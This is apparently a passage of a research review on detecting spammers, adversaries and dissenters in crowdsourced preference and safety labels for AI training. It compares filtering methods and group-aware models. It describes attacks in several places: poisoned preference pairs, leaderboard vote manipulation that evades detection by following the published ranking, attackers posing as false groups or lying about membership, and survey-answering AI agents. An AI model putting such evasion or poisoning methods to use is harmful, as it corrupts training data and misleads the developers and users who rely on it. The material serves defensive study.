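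Fleisig and colleagues used two datasets. In DICES-350, 123 annotators, 19 of whom had spam marks, rated chatbot conversations as safe, unsafe or unsure. The other dataset is a survey in which 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, answered 16 questions about their working lives on a seven-point scale. Forty of these workers had spam marks. For each filter, the researchers ranked the annotators by score and tracked the results as they removed more people from the bottom of the ranking. They also tried a random ranking for comparison.

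### Kappa and CrowdTruth

One filter used the competence score from MACE, the estimated probability that an annotator gives the true answer instead of a spam label. The other two measured agreement directly.

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two annotators for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share expected if each kept the same mix of answers but ignored the content. Suppose two annotators each call 60% of conversations safe and 40% unsafe. They would agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% by chance. If they agree on 70%, κ is 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. Someone who calls everything safe agrees with either of them 60% of the time, which is also the chance rate, so κ is 0.

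Fleisig and colleagues scored each annotator by their average kappa with the other annotators. In preference data with a shuffled response order, the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is close to one half, so κ is roughly 2p_o − 1, where p_o is the observed agreement. Ranking annotators by kappa is then almost the same as ranking them by observed agreement.

CrowdTruth is a set of quality scores intended to preserve disagreement that comes from ambiguous items. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) defines an annotator's score as the average similarity between their labels and those of each other annotator, multiplied by the average similarity between their labels and everyone else's combined. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of votes, which for two individuals choosing between A and B is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't.

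Suppose ten annotators split seven to three in the same way on every comparison. A member of the majority agrees with six of the nine others, whose combined votes are 6 to 3, so CrowdTruth's first-round score for that annotator is 6/9 × 6/√(6² + 3²) = 0.60. A member of the minority scores 2/9 × 2/√(7² + 2²) = 0.06. CrowdTruth then recalculates the scores, giving more weight to agreement with high-scoring annotators. In the second round, the majority's score rises to 0.85 and the minority's falls to 0.008, even though the three dissenters always agree with one another.

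CrowdTruth makes some allowance for ambiguity by giving less weight to items on which annotators disagree. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives an example with 20 workers, in which one who disagrees with the other 19 is penalized heavily, but everyone is penalized less when the group splits evenly. In the first round, an item's weight is the share of pairs of annotators who agree on it. If 20 people divide evenly among ten possible answers, the weight is only 0.05. With two possible answers, however, it is 0.90 for a 19-to-1 split and 0.47 for a 10-to-10 split. An evenly split comparison in preference data therefore still counts about half as much as a nearly unanimous one.

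### What the filters removed

Removing nobody gave an accuracy of 85% on DICES-350 and 81% on the MTurk survey. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa beat 85% when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and did best when they removed the lowest-scoring 2 to 4%, or between two and five people. CrowdTruth and random removal soon fell below 85%. On the MTurk survey, no filter did better than removing nobody.

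The number of correct classifications rises by one for each spammer removed and falls by one for each honest annotator removed. So at every cut-off on the MTurk survey, at least half of the people removed were honest. On DICES-350, removals after the first few people included more honest annotators than spammers.

A filter can fail this test and still be better than chance. Only 15% of the DICES-350 annotators had spam marks, so a filter whose removals were one-third spammers would catch them at about twice the rate of random selection but would still reduce accuracy. An operator who thinks one spammer does more harm than the loss of one honest person might still want to use it. The other measurements show what would be lost by doing so.

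As the filters removed more people, the average entropy of the labels on an item fell, and it fell fastest under CrowdTruth. Entropy is zero if everyone agrees. The standard deviation of the labels also fell under all three filters on the MTurk survey, and under CrowdTruth on DICES-350.

Lower diversity could be an improvement if the spammers were adding noise, so Fleisig and colleagues also compared the filtered labels with those of annotators with no spam marks. On the MTurk survey, mean absolute error changed little until a filter had removed about 5% of annotators, and then rose. On DICES-350 it eventually rose too, fastest under CrowdTruth. Kullback–Leibler divergence eventually rose on the MTurk survey and fluctuated widely on DICES-350.

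Fleisig and colleagues conclude that operators should remove fewer than 5% of annotators based on their labels. Heavier filtering can change the majority label as well as the spread of labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts.

### Spammers who were less random than honest annotators

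Filters based on agreement work best against people who click at random, but few of the real spammers did so. Fleisig and colleagues calculated the entropy of each annotator's labels across all items. Most spammers had ordinary entropy and filter scores, so these measures did not distinguish them from honest annotators. The spammers who did stand out, mainly in DICES-350, had unusually low entropy because they gave nearly the same answer every time.

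About 61% of the ratings in DICES-350 were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). An annotator with this mix of labels has an entropy of 1.2 bits. A spammer who chooses at random among the three answers has an entropy of 1.6 bits, and one who always answers "safe" has an entropy of 0. An honest annotator who responds to the content will usually fall between the two.

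Always answering "safe" also matches about 61% of individual ratings, and a careful annotator with stricter standards may not do much better. Aroyo and colleagues had trust-and-safety experts label the same conversations, and the annotators' majority label differed from the expert label on 34% of them. In most of these cases, the expert label was "unsafe" and the majority label was "safe". An annotator who always agreed with the experts would therefore have been in the minority about a third of the time, and an agreement filter would have counted this against them.

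### Simulated random and fixed spam

Fleisig and colleagues repeated the test with simulated spammers to find out which behaviour each filter could detect. Random spammers chose answers at random, while fixed spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer. The table shows whether each filter was ever clearly more accurate than removing nobody.

| Filter | DICES-350: real | DICES-350: random | DICES-350: fixed | MTurk: real | MTurk: random | MTurk: fixed |
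|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| CrowdTruth | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

Every filter worked against random spam, and accuracy was highest when they removed as many people as there were spammers. Many papers report success against simulated random spammers, but this is therefore only weak evidence that a filter will find real spammers.

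MACE estimates a distribution of spam labels for each annotator, so it can represent a fixed spammer, who always gives the same answer. On DICES-350, it identified the fixed spammers perfectly. On the MTurk survey, however, most questions had the same most common answer. A person who always gave that answer matched MACE's estimate of the truth on almost every question, and so looked more competent than the honest respondents.

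Kappa's failure on fixed spam is harder to explain. Fleisig and colleagues attribute it to the high agreement spammers get by always giving a common answer, but kappa subtracts that agreement, so these spammers score 0 with anyone whose answers vary. When two annotators both always give the same answer, observed and expected agreement are both 1, and kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. The result may therefore depend on how the software handled those pairs. The failure in the simulation did not carry over to the real spammers in DICES-350, where kappa did about as well as MACE.

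Researchers still use simple agreement cut-offs. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on the discussion site Reddit, classed workers as malicious if they matched the majority of the other seven annotators on fewer than 25% of posts. It removed their labels and had the posts annotated again. Most posts took neither side on Brexit, a few were against it and very few were for it. If these were the only three answers, someone clicking at random would match the majority a third of the time on average, above the cut-off. Someone who always answered "neither" would pass easily.

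### Where the spam marks came from

These accuracy figures depend on spam marks that may be wrong. For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues looked for annotators who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. The second criterion guarantees that some marked spammers have zero entropy, so the finding that recognisable spammers are repetitive is partly circular, at least for this dataset.

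The MTurk marks did not depend on the ratings. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, read the respondents' written answers by hand, looking for identical text from several respondents, text copied from the question, numbers the question did not ask for, and incoherent replies. The survey is therefore a more independent test of the filters, and the filters did worse on it. But 16 answers per person is little data, and the questions were about personal opinions and experiences, which have no common correct answer.

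Even a manual check can affect some groups more than others. The DICES-350 check removed 14 of 61 men but 5 of 62 women, and 6 of 29 Black annotators but none of 22 Latine annotators, based on a comparison of the published counts before and after it. These numbers are small, so some of the difference may be chance. But a filter scored against this check would get 100% by removing exactly the same annotators, even though it would reproduce the imbalance.

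To check for such an imbalance, an operator needs truthful demographic data. In the MTurk survey, 52% of respondents said they answer questions about age untruthfully, and 41.5% said the same of questions about gender.

Both datasets date from 2023, and some spammers can now let a language model choose their answers instead of clicking at random. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of cheating. Such answers vary with the content and tend to agree with one another, so they look neither random nor fixed. The paper proposes a score that measures how strongly workers' answers correlate after accounting for a language model's labels. The score detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourcing datasets without the correct answers. However, a sincere annotator who usually agrees with the language model would have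 little correlation left and could look like a cheat.

### Tests with deliberate attackers

Unlike a spammer, an adversary may be willing to read every response, work at a normal speed and write sensible comments. Neither dataset that Fleisig and colleagues used has known adversaries, so their results are not direct evidence of how many a filter would catch. But most of the real spammers looked like ordinary annotators, perhaps without trying to, so adversaries who deliberately imitate ordinary annotators may be even harder to catch.

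*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) comes closer to testing this. It uses data from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by having visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers. Its detector calculates how probable a visitor's votes would be for someone with typical preferences, and flags the visitor if at most 1% of simulated typical visitors look as unusual. It could identify attackers who voted for one model whenever it appeared and at random otherwise, but attackers who otherwise followed the published ranking avoided it easily.

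The site could expose these attackers again by publishing a slightly altered ranking, because the attackers would copy its errors. Larger alterations made detection easier but gave honest visitors a less accurate ranking. The method also assumes that honest visitors have similar preferences, so it would probably flag many more than 1% of visitors with sincere but unusual tastes.

Hosseini and colleagues, whose method can reverse a label flipper's votes by assigning a negative weight, also simulated three reliable annotators and one adversary who flipped labels at random, either a quarter or half of the time. The adversary's weight ended near zero or slightly positive, so the method reduced the adversary's influence but did not reverse the votes. The simulations did not include an attacker who lied about only one topic, which would be a harder case.

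*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) jointly estimates the responses' scores and each annotator's β, the multiplier on the score gap described earlier. Here β ranges from −1 to 1. The method outperformed earlier ones in tests with added spammers and adversarial workers. The tests measured the quality of the resulting ranking, which can be high even if the method ignores some honest annotators.

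The formula shows how that could happen. Given the current scores, and leaving aside a mild prior, the method sets

β = Σ dᵢ / (2 Σ κᵢdᵢ²),

where dᵢ is the score of the response the annotator chose minus the score of the one they rejected, and κᵢ is a positive weight (unrelated to Cohen's kappa). Suppose an annotator sides with the majority on six comparisons with a score gap of 1, and against it on two with a gap of 3, where about 95% of people would choose the other response. The gaps add up to 6 − 6 = 0, so β is 0. The model treats this person as a random spammer, and all eight labels lose their influence. A targeted adversary with the same labels would get the same β, but so would a dissenter.

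### Detecting poisoned pairs

Some defences examine the comparisons instead of the annotators. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) added poisoned pairs of images to preference data for an image generator, then tested whether six statistical detectors could find them. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs, which means random guessing would catch 5% of the poisoned ones.

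Two detectors used a reward model trained on clean data to flag pairs in which the preferred image scored unexpectedly low, either by itself or relative to the rejected image. They caught 8.6% and 4.5% of the poisoned pairs. The other four looked for outliers in numerical representations of the images, and the best of them caught 23.8%. Duan and colleagues caution that this detector's performance may partly reflect the use of different image generators for the poisoned and clean pairs. At a 1% false-alarm rate, no detector caught more than 6.4%.

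If 2% of 10,000 pairs were poisoned, the better reward-based detector would flag about 17 poisoned pairs and 490 clean ones. These figures are for images and may differ for text. The detectors did not use annotator identities, so the experiment does not test whether an operator could have found the attacker by combining evidence across many pairs.

### Why most flagged annotators may be honest

Even a filter much better than these would flag many honest people if adversaries were rare. Suppose a developer has 1,000 annotators, of whom 30 are adversaries and 150 are dissenters. The flagging rates in the table are hypothetical because none of the studies above measured them for real adversaries and dissenters.

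| Group | Annotators | Share flagged | Number flagged | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries | 30 | 80% | 24 | 6 |
| Dissenters | 150 | 20% | 30 | 120 |
| Everyone else | 820 | 2% | 16 | 804 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 70 | 930 |

The filter catches four-fifths of the adversaries, but only 24 of the 70 people it flags (34%) are adversaries. Dissenters are the largest group flagged, at 43%. If the crowd had five adversaries instead of 30, they would make up only about 8% of those flagged. If the other groups stayed the same size, the crowd would need more than 58 adversaries for most of those flagged to be adversaries.

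Removing all 70 improves the data on some questions and worsens it on others. It clearly helps where every honest annotator agrees, because the adversaries' share of the votes falls from 3% to 0.6%. But suppose the 150 dissenters choose B and the other honest annotators choose A, so that B's true share is 15.5%. If the adversaries also choose B, filtering lowers B's measured share from 18.0% to 13.6%, and the error shrinks only from 2.5 to 1.9 percentage points. If the adversaries choose A, filtering lowers B's measured share from 15.0% to 12.9%, and the error grows from 0.5 to 2.6 points.

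Flagging fewer dissenters would make a flag more informative than catching the remaining adversaries would. Catching all 30 adversaries would raise their share of the flagged group only from 34% to 39%, while flagging dissenters at the same 2% rate as everyone else would raise that share to 55%.

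## Models that estimate a separate answer for each group

An operator can avoid wrongly flagging some dissenters if it judges each annotator's reliability by agreement with their own group instead of the whole crowd. The model allows each comparison to have a separate correct answer for each group. An annotator who always prefers secular replies then counts as reliable if other secular annotators do the same. The operator can ask annotators which group they belong to or infer the groups from their labels. An attacker can exploit the first approach by lying about membership and the second by labelling as a group would.

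### NUTMEG

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, give every annotator a known group, such as an age band or a gender, and assume that labels arise in four steps:

1. For each item i and group k, draw a correct answer T_ik, with all answers equally likely.
2. For each annotator j who labels the item, decide whether they are spamming. The probability that they are not is their competence, θ_j.
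3. If they are not spamming, they give their own group's answer, T_ik.
4. If they are spamming, they draw a label from a personal distribution ξ_j that ignores the item.

MACE has the same steps as NUTMEG but only one correct answer per item. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, therefore places NUTMEG in the same family as Dawid–Skene. The groups in NUTMEG share no parameters, so fitting it is equivalent to running MACE on each group separately. Suppose seven religious annotators always choose one reply and three secular annotators always choose the other. MACE, fitted to all ten together, gives the three secular annotators a competence near 0, while NUTMEG gives all ten a competence near 1.

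NUTMEG can also estimate a group's answer to an item that nobody in the group has labelled. It finds other items on which the remaining groups had the same estimated answers as on this one, and averages the missing group's estimates for those items. If the minority agreed with the majority on 80% of them, NUTMEG gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.8 for the minority on this item. This is a sensible guess, but it can't detect whether the minority disagrees on this one.

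Ivey and colleagues use "spam" for any departure from the group's answer, whatever the motive. Their prior for competence puts 41% of its probability at the extremes, below 0.1 or above 0.9. Real annotators may not fall into two such distinct groups. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* measured how inconsistently people judged similar prompts in a dataset about harm, and found a continuous range with no separate peaks for good and bad annotators. However, the prior has only about as much influence as one observation, so it matters mainly for annotators who gave few labels.

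### How many labels a small group needs

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on 150 simulated annotators, with 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each of the 500 items had two possible answers and five labels, or about 17 labels per annotator. The share of items on which the two groups had opposite answers varied from none to all. Each annotator also had their own rate of random spamming, and the average rate varied from 0 to 25%.

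As the groups disagreed more, majority vote, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two other single-answer models remained accurate for the majority but became steadily less accurate for the minority. NUTMEG recovered most of the answers from both groups. Its competence estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. It was less accurate for the minority than for the majority, and its accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22% as spam rose from 0 to 25%. It also overestimated disagreement between the groups when true disagreement was rare, because a single spam label can look like a difference of opinion.

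In another simulation, the groups disagreed on 20% of items and the spam rate was 10%. A minority of 30% needed five labels per item for NUTMEG to recover its answers with 92% accuracy. A minority of 10% would have needed more than 15. The reason is that annotators were assigned at random, so many items had no minority label at all:

| Minority's share of annotators | Labels per item | Average minority labels per item | Items with no minority label |
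|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 20% | 5 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 10% | 15 | 1.5 | 21% |

Copying the majority's answer would already be right for the minority on 80% of items, so 92% is a gain of only 12 points. Simple arithmetic also predicts about 92%. With a minority of 30%, 17% of items have no minority label, and a guess is right on about 80% of those. On the rest, even a single label is right 95% of the time, because half of the random spam is correct by chance.

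Ivey and colleagues recommend recruiting enough people from each group rather than just buying more labels. Even on Community Alignment prompts with ten annotators, a group making up 10% of the crowd would be missing about a third of the time if annotators were assigned at random. PRISM has only one label per item, so NUTMEG cannot compare an annotator's labels with those of others in the same group.

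The simulated spammers acted independently, and there were no deliberate attackers. Small groups would be easy to attack. With a 20% minority and five labels per item, 41% of items have exactly one minority label. That label alone determines the group's estimated answer, whereas under majority vote it would be one vote in five.

### NUTMEG on real labels

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real data using POPQUORN, a set of texts that people rated for politeness and offensiveness. They ran NUTMEG separately for gender, age, race and education, then trained a language model with a separate output for each group. They compared its predictions with the full distribution of labels from new annotators in the same groups, so losing a minority's labels would lower the score.

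Training on NUTMEG's answers gave better predictions of politeness than training on majority votes, MACE's answers or the unfiltered labels. The methods did not differ significantly on offensiveness. When Ivey and colleagues read the offensiveness examples, they found many disagreements that had little to do with demographics. For example, some annotators objected to an encouraging remark because it contained vulgar language, while others did not.

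The test also left out any group that supplied 5% or less of the labels, so that each output had enough training data. It therefore provides no evidence about the smallest minorities.

### Inferring groups from agreement

Many datasets don't record declared groups, and those groups may not match the divisions that matter. Chhan and colleagues therefore look for groups in the labels. Their *Crowd-PrefRL* uses the Spectral Meta-Learner, which calculates each annotator's weight from how their labels vary together with everyone else's.

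With votes for A coded as +1 and votes for B as −1, and each answer correct equally often, the agreement formula given earlier implies that two annotators with accuracies p_a and p_b have a covariance of

(2p_a − 1)(2p_b − 1).

Accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 give a covariance of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The covariance between two different annotators is thus the product of one number for each. The leading eigenvector of the covariance table approximately recovers these numbers, up to a common scale. Its entries are used as the weights v_i, and the estimated answer is the sign of Σ v_i f_i, where f_i is annotator i's vote. A random spammer gets a weight near zero.

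A sincere minority also changes the weights. Suppose 11 annotators always agree with one another, and four others always agree among themselves but differ from the 11 on a fifth of comparisons. Each of the four then gets 0.75 times the weight of each of the 11. If the groups differ on half of comparisons, the four get zero weight. If they differ on more than half, the four get negative weights, so their votes count toward the responses they rejected. An operator can avoid this by using the weights to separate the two groups, then estimating each group's answers separately.

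Chhan and colleagues tried this with a simulated one-legged robot. Of 15 simulated users, 11 preferred faster forward movement and four preferred higher jumps. All of them judged 100 pairs of movements. Early in the robot's training, the users' weights fell into two groups, divided roughly at zero. Once the robot had learned to move forward fast and jump high at the same time, the two groups mostly preferred the same movements, so their weights no longer separated.

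The researchers repeated the test with 110 majority and 40 minority users. By a standard statistical criterion, the best number of clusters was two early in training and one later. The answers estimated from the early clusters had an error rate of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority.

These results suggest that an operator can recover a sizeable minority's preferences without asking who belongs to it, if the groups disagree on the comparisons. A religious division would not show up in a batch of mostly factual comparisons. The weights can also fail to distinguish careless users from dissenters. In the earlier example with four dissenters, a majority member who misjudged about one comparison in seven would get nearly the same weight as the dissenters. The method requires every user to judge every pair, and it assumes that more than half of users share one goal. Chhan and colleagues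 did not test it against a coordinated attack.

### Separating small groups from errors

Another way to infer groups is to use the model being trained instead of overlapping labels. Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, begin with a conflict between two common remedies. Some methods give more weight to examples with large errors, because models usually fit minority examples badly. Others discard these examples, because models also fit mislabelled examples badly. The size of the error alone does not show whether an example is from a minority or mislabelled.

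Their method, GraSP, also looks at how each example would change the model. For a simple classifier that predicts the probability p of a yes, the gradient of the loss for an example with features x and label y (1 for yes, 0 for no) is

(p − y) × (x, 1).

As with the reward-model updates described earlier, examples the model already fits have gradients near zero, while the gradients of badly fitted examples still differ from one another and can form groups.

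GraSP trains an ordinary classifier, computes these gradients and compares their directions within each class. It then applies DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that treats dense regions as groups and isolated points as outliers. DBSCAN does not require the number of groups in advance. The operator discards the outliers and trains a final model to reduce the highest loss among the groups.

The table gives the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the inferred groups match the true ones exactly and about 0 when the match is no better than chance. George is an earlier method for inferring groups.

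| Dataset | George | DBSCAN on original features | GraSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, 5% of labels flipped | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Bird photographs with added errors | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Criminal reoffending records | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Online comments | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

GraSP identified the groups best on all four datasets, but the benefit for the final model varied. On the synthetic data with flipped labels, accuracy for the worst-served group was 80.0% with GraSP and 53.3% with ordinary training. On the reoffending records, the figures were 47.4% and 47.1%. On the bird photographs without added errors, George reached 75.2% and GraSP 68.5%, although GraSP had identified the groups far more accurately.

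The added errors were random label flips and distorted images, which tend to be isolated. Colluders who push the model in the same direction would produce similar gradients, so DBSCAN could treat them as a legitimate group. If the model performed worst on that group, the final training stage would give it extra weight. A dissenter whose gradients resembled nobody else's could be discarded as an error. Zeng and colleagues tested neither case and did not use preference data.

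### False groups and the length of the list

No clustering method can reliably exclude attackers who imitate a group. Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, work out what an operator can still achieve. In their model, each observation is a vector, which could be the set of reward weights that best fits one annotator's labels. The observations come from the mixture

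X = Σ_i w_i D_i(μ_i) + εQ,

where honest group i supplies a share w_i of the observations, scattered around its average μ_i. The adversary supplies the remaining share ε from any distribution Q.

Suppose 1,000 annotators consist of three honest groups of 600, 250 and 50, plus 100 adversaries. The adversaries can split into two sets of 50, each labeling as if it were a real community with its own preferences. Each false group is then as large and as internally consistent as the smallest honest group, so the labels alone cannot show which of the three is honest. An algorithm that returned only three averages could not guarantee that the honest group of 50 was among them.

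The solution is to return a longer list of candidates. To guarantee a close estimate for every honest group, the list may need at least

k + ε/w_min

entries, where k is the number of honest groups and w_min is the share of the smallest. In the example this is 3 + 0.10/0.05 = 5. The table rounds down the extra term, since part of a group is too small to pass for a whole one.

| Smallest honest group | Extra entries with 10% adversaries |
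|---|---|
| 20% | 0 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 5% | 2 |
| 2% | 5 |
| 1% | 10 |

If there are fewer adversaries than members of the smallest group, they cannot form a false group of that size, and a list of k entries can be enough. Once there are as many adversaries as members of the smallest group, protecting that group requires accepting at least one false candidate.

Dmitriev and colleagues give an algorithm whose list comes close to this length. The operator supplies a lower limit w_low on the size of any group worth finding, but does not need to know the true group sizes or the number of adversaries. The algorithm has two stages:

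1. Use an existing method to produce many possible centres, and draw a small ball and one three times as wide around each. When the wide ball contains at most twice as many points as the small one, it probably holds a whole cluster. Set its points aside as a candidate group, remove the small ball's points from the data, and repeat.
2. Within each candidate group, estimate the average under many different assumptions about the share of honest points. Discard estimates that have too few points nearby, and merge near-duplicates.

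The list has at most k plus a constant times ε/w_low entries. Earlier methods with a guarantee for such small groups treated every other honest group as outliers too, so their lists grew in proportion to 1/w_low. The new algorithm's error for a group depends mainly on the ratio of adversaries to members of that group. For bell-shaped groups, no algorithm can improve on this error by more than a constant factor without returning a much longer list.

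The guarantee requires well-separated groups, and the necessary distance grows as w_low shrinks. Annotators' views may instead vary gradually, without clear gaps between groups. Even distinct groups could overlap, because an estimate of a person's reward weights from 19 labels would be very noisy. Dmitriev and colleagues tested their algorithm only on synthetic data. One experiment had seven honest groups with shares from 30% down to 2%, and 12% adversarial points. For these shares, the lower bound is 7 + 0.12/0.02 = 13 entries. The algorithm clearly outperformed the earlier method that also had a guarantee, and it matched or outperformed common clustering methods such as k-means and DBSCAN.

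### False claims of membership

Asking annotators for their group does not remove the problem, because attackers can lie. Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017), in *MTurk Character Misrepresentation*, measured how often paid workers do so. They first surveyed about 1,000 MTurk workers on their characteristics, when the answers did not affect pay. They later offered the same workers studies restricted to certain groups, and counted workers who changed their earlier answer to qualify as impostors. In a control study, they asked the same question without restricting entry.

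| Requirement | Met it in the earlier survey | Impostors among paid respondents | Changed answer when entry was open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50 or over | 13% | 43% | 0% |
| Raised Catholic | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Female | 49% | 25% | 0% |

Small groups are especially vulnerable to false membership claims, because even a small share of outsiders can make up much of the declared group. Suppose 3% of outsiders claim to belong to a group. In a crowd of 1,000, a group with 500 real members would gain about 15 impostors. A group with 50 real members would gain about 29, who would make up 36% of the declared group.

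Sharpe Wessling and colleagues recommend recording participants' characteristics in a separate survey, before anyone can gain by lying. This works against people who want access to a paid task. But an attacker who wants to change a model's answers about religion may register under a false identity long before any question on that subject appears.

Software now makes this easier. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave detection tests to respondents on seven platforms. The failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that recruits from MTurk, compared with 2.4% among people tested in person. Some failures may have come from people who pasted in text or looked up answers. The tests caught every purpose-built agent except the one whose designer knew the tests. They never caught that agent, but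 it cost $6.23 to run per survey, and each survey paid only $1. That loss would deter someone doing surveys for money, but probably not someone who wanted to influence a widely used model.

Verifying identities makes extra accounts harder to create. *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a review by the survey research organisation NORC, recommends panels that invite a random sample of people with verified contact details instead of letting anyone sign up. It also warns that strict screening can exclude genuine respondents with poor internet connections, little digital experience or unusual patterns of answers. Verification can confirm that an account belongs to a real person, but not that the person has reported their religion or politics truthfully.

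An operator could compare each annotator's declared group with the group inferred from their labels, and investigate mismatches. This would catch careless impostors, but it would also flag sincere members who disagree with their group, and would miss impostors who label like typical members except on the targeted questions.

### Disagreement within groups

NUTMEG assumes that everyone in a group gives the same answer when they are trying, but real groups are less uniform. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) examined four datasets of toxicity, hate-speech and safety ratings. For each comment, it looked for any set of at least three annotators whose ratings had a single peak, whatever the members had in common. In the two datasets with only five or six ratings per comment, some comments had no such set. For example, if five people rate a comment 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, any three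 of them have a gap in their ratings.

The researchers suspect that some relevant groups were missing from such small samples. In the two datasets with about 70 or more ratings per comment, they always found a set with a single peak. This does not mean that demographic groups are uniform, because the sets could contain any mixture of people. Gender and race helped explain disagreement, and differences were larger between groups further apart, such as very religious and irreligious annotators. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that about 20 annotators per comment are enough to measure these effects reliably, far more than most preference datasets have.

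Dividing people into smaller groups makes each group more uniform but leaves it with fewer labels. Two genders, three age bands and four ethnic groups make 24 combinations, so with ten labels per comparison, each combination has less than half a label on average. Ivey and colleagues avoid this by analysing one characteristic at a time, but this cannot capture a view that only, say, older religious women share. Clustering by behaviour might find such a group if it had enough members. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests collecting richer labels, such as by offering a third option besides A and B, because simple choices may not be enough to identify different kinds of preference.

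### The lone dissenter

An annotator who disagrees with their own group still looks unreliable. If a religious person prefers secular replies to grief, NUTMEG would estimate a lower competence for them within its religious group, just as it would if they were part of a religious majority. Giving that person a group of one does not help, because their labels would then define the group's answers and the model could not tell whether the person was sincere, careless or hostile.

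Models that predict each annotator separately have a related weakness. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found larger prediction errors for annotators who disagreed more with others in the same dataset. It also found no significant evidence that supplying more labels made an annotator easier to predict. Asking a dissenter for more labels may therefore improve predictions less than finding other annotators who share their view.

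Protecting everyone means protecting even a group of one, which has a share of 0.1% in a crowd of 1,000. With 10% adversaries, the list would then need up to 100 extra entries under the list-size bound, one for each adversary. An operator who accepts that the list won't protect everyone can still avoid some of the harm by giving people who fit no group an ordinary vote instead of a low weight. Each unmatched adversary would also get a vote, but only one.

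### Choosing which views count

A list of candidate views does not determine what a model should say. In the example with three honest and two false groups, weighting all five candidates equally would give adversaries 40% of the influence, although they make up 10% of annotators. Weighting candidates by group size would limit the adversaries to 10% but leave the smallest honest group with 5%. Training for the worst-served group could favour whichever false group made the most extreme demands.

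In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) propose consulting the people a text targets when judging whether it is offensive. Their system predicts which group a text might harm and how members of that group would rate it. They argue that members are the most affected and usually have the most relevant experience. Adding annotators' demographics and survey answers reduced the average error in predicting an individual's rating from 0.88 to 0.69 points on a scale from 0 to 4. This approach gives small groups a say on the text that affects them most, but it also lets an attacker work out which group to join. It doesn't cover the many preference questions that have no targeted group, such as how to console a stranger.

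According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), jury learning models every annotator and lets practitioners set the weight of each demographic group when they apply the model. Chhan and colleagues leave open how to handle the groups they infer, but mention balancing the groups' goals, training a separate reward model for each group, or letting people assign the weights. Separate models avoid a single compromise between groups, but the operator still has to decide which groups get a model and which users each model serves.

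Trusted ratings can help choose among the candidates, but whoever selects the trusted raters influences which views are kept. If all the trusted raters come from the group of 600, they may reject the honest group of 50 along with the two false groups.

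## Gold questions, repeated questions and other evidence beyond agreement

Operators often cannot tell an honest group of annotators from an imitation of one by their labels alone. They can also collect ratings from people they trust, answers to questions with known answers, answers to repeated questions, written reasons, and records of how each account behaved. Most of this evidence works well against annotators who do not read the responses, but little of it works against someone who reads carefully and lies about a few of them.

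### A few trusted ratings

An operator who personally rates a few responses can find good responses across the whole set even if most other raters collude. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves this for a crowd in which a share α of raters is reliable. Reliable raters make independent errors and rank the responses roughly as the operator would. The others may coordinate and know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The operator aims to select a share β of the responses whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best share β.

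Reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they should form one large cluster. If they make up a fraction α of the crowd, there can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size, or five when α is 20%. The operator can rate a few randomly chosen responses, compare each cluster's ratings with their own, and keep the cluster that matches best.

Because two raters rarely rate the same response, the algorithm finds the clusters by estimating a list of favourite responses for every rater rather than comparing raters directly. It chooses the lists that best fit the observed ratings while limiting the nuclear norm of the table they form, a quantity that stays small when many raters share the same list. It then scores each list by the operator's ratings and combines the top-scoring fraction α. No list may contain more than a fraction β of the responses. Without this limit, a spammer who rated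 half of all responses excellent would outweigh honest raters who approved of only a tenth.

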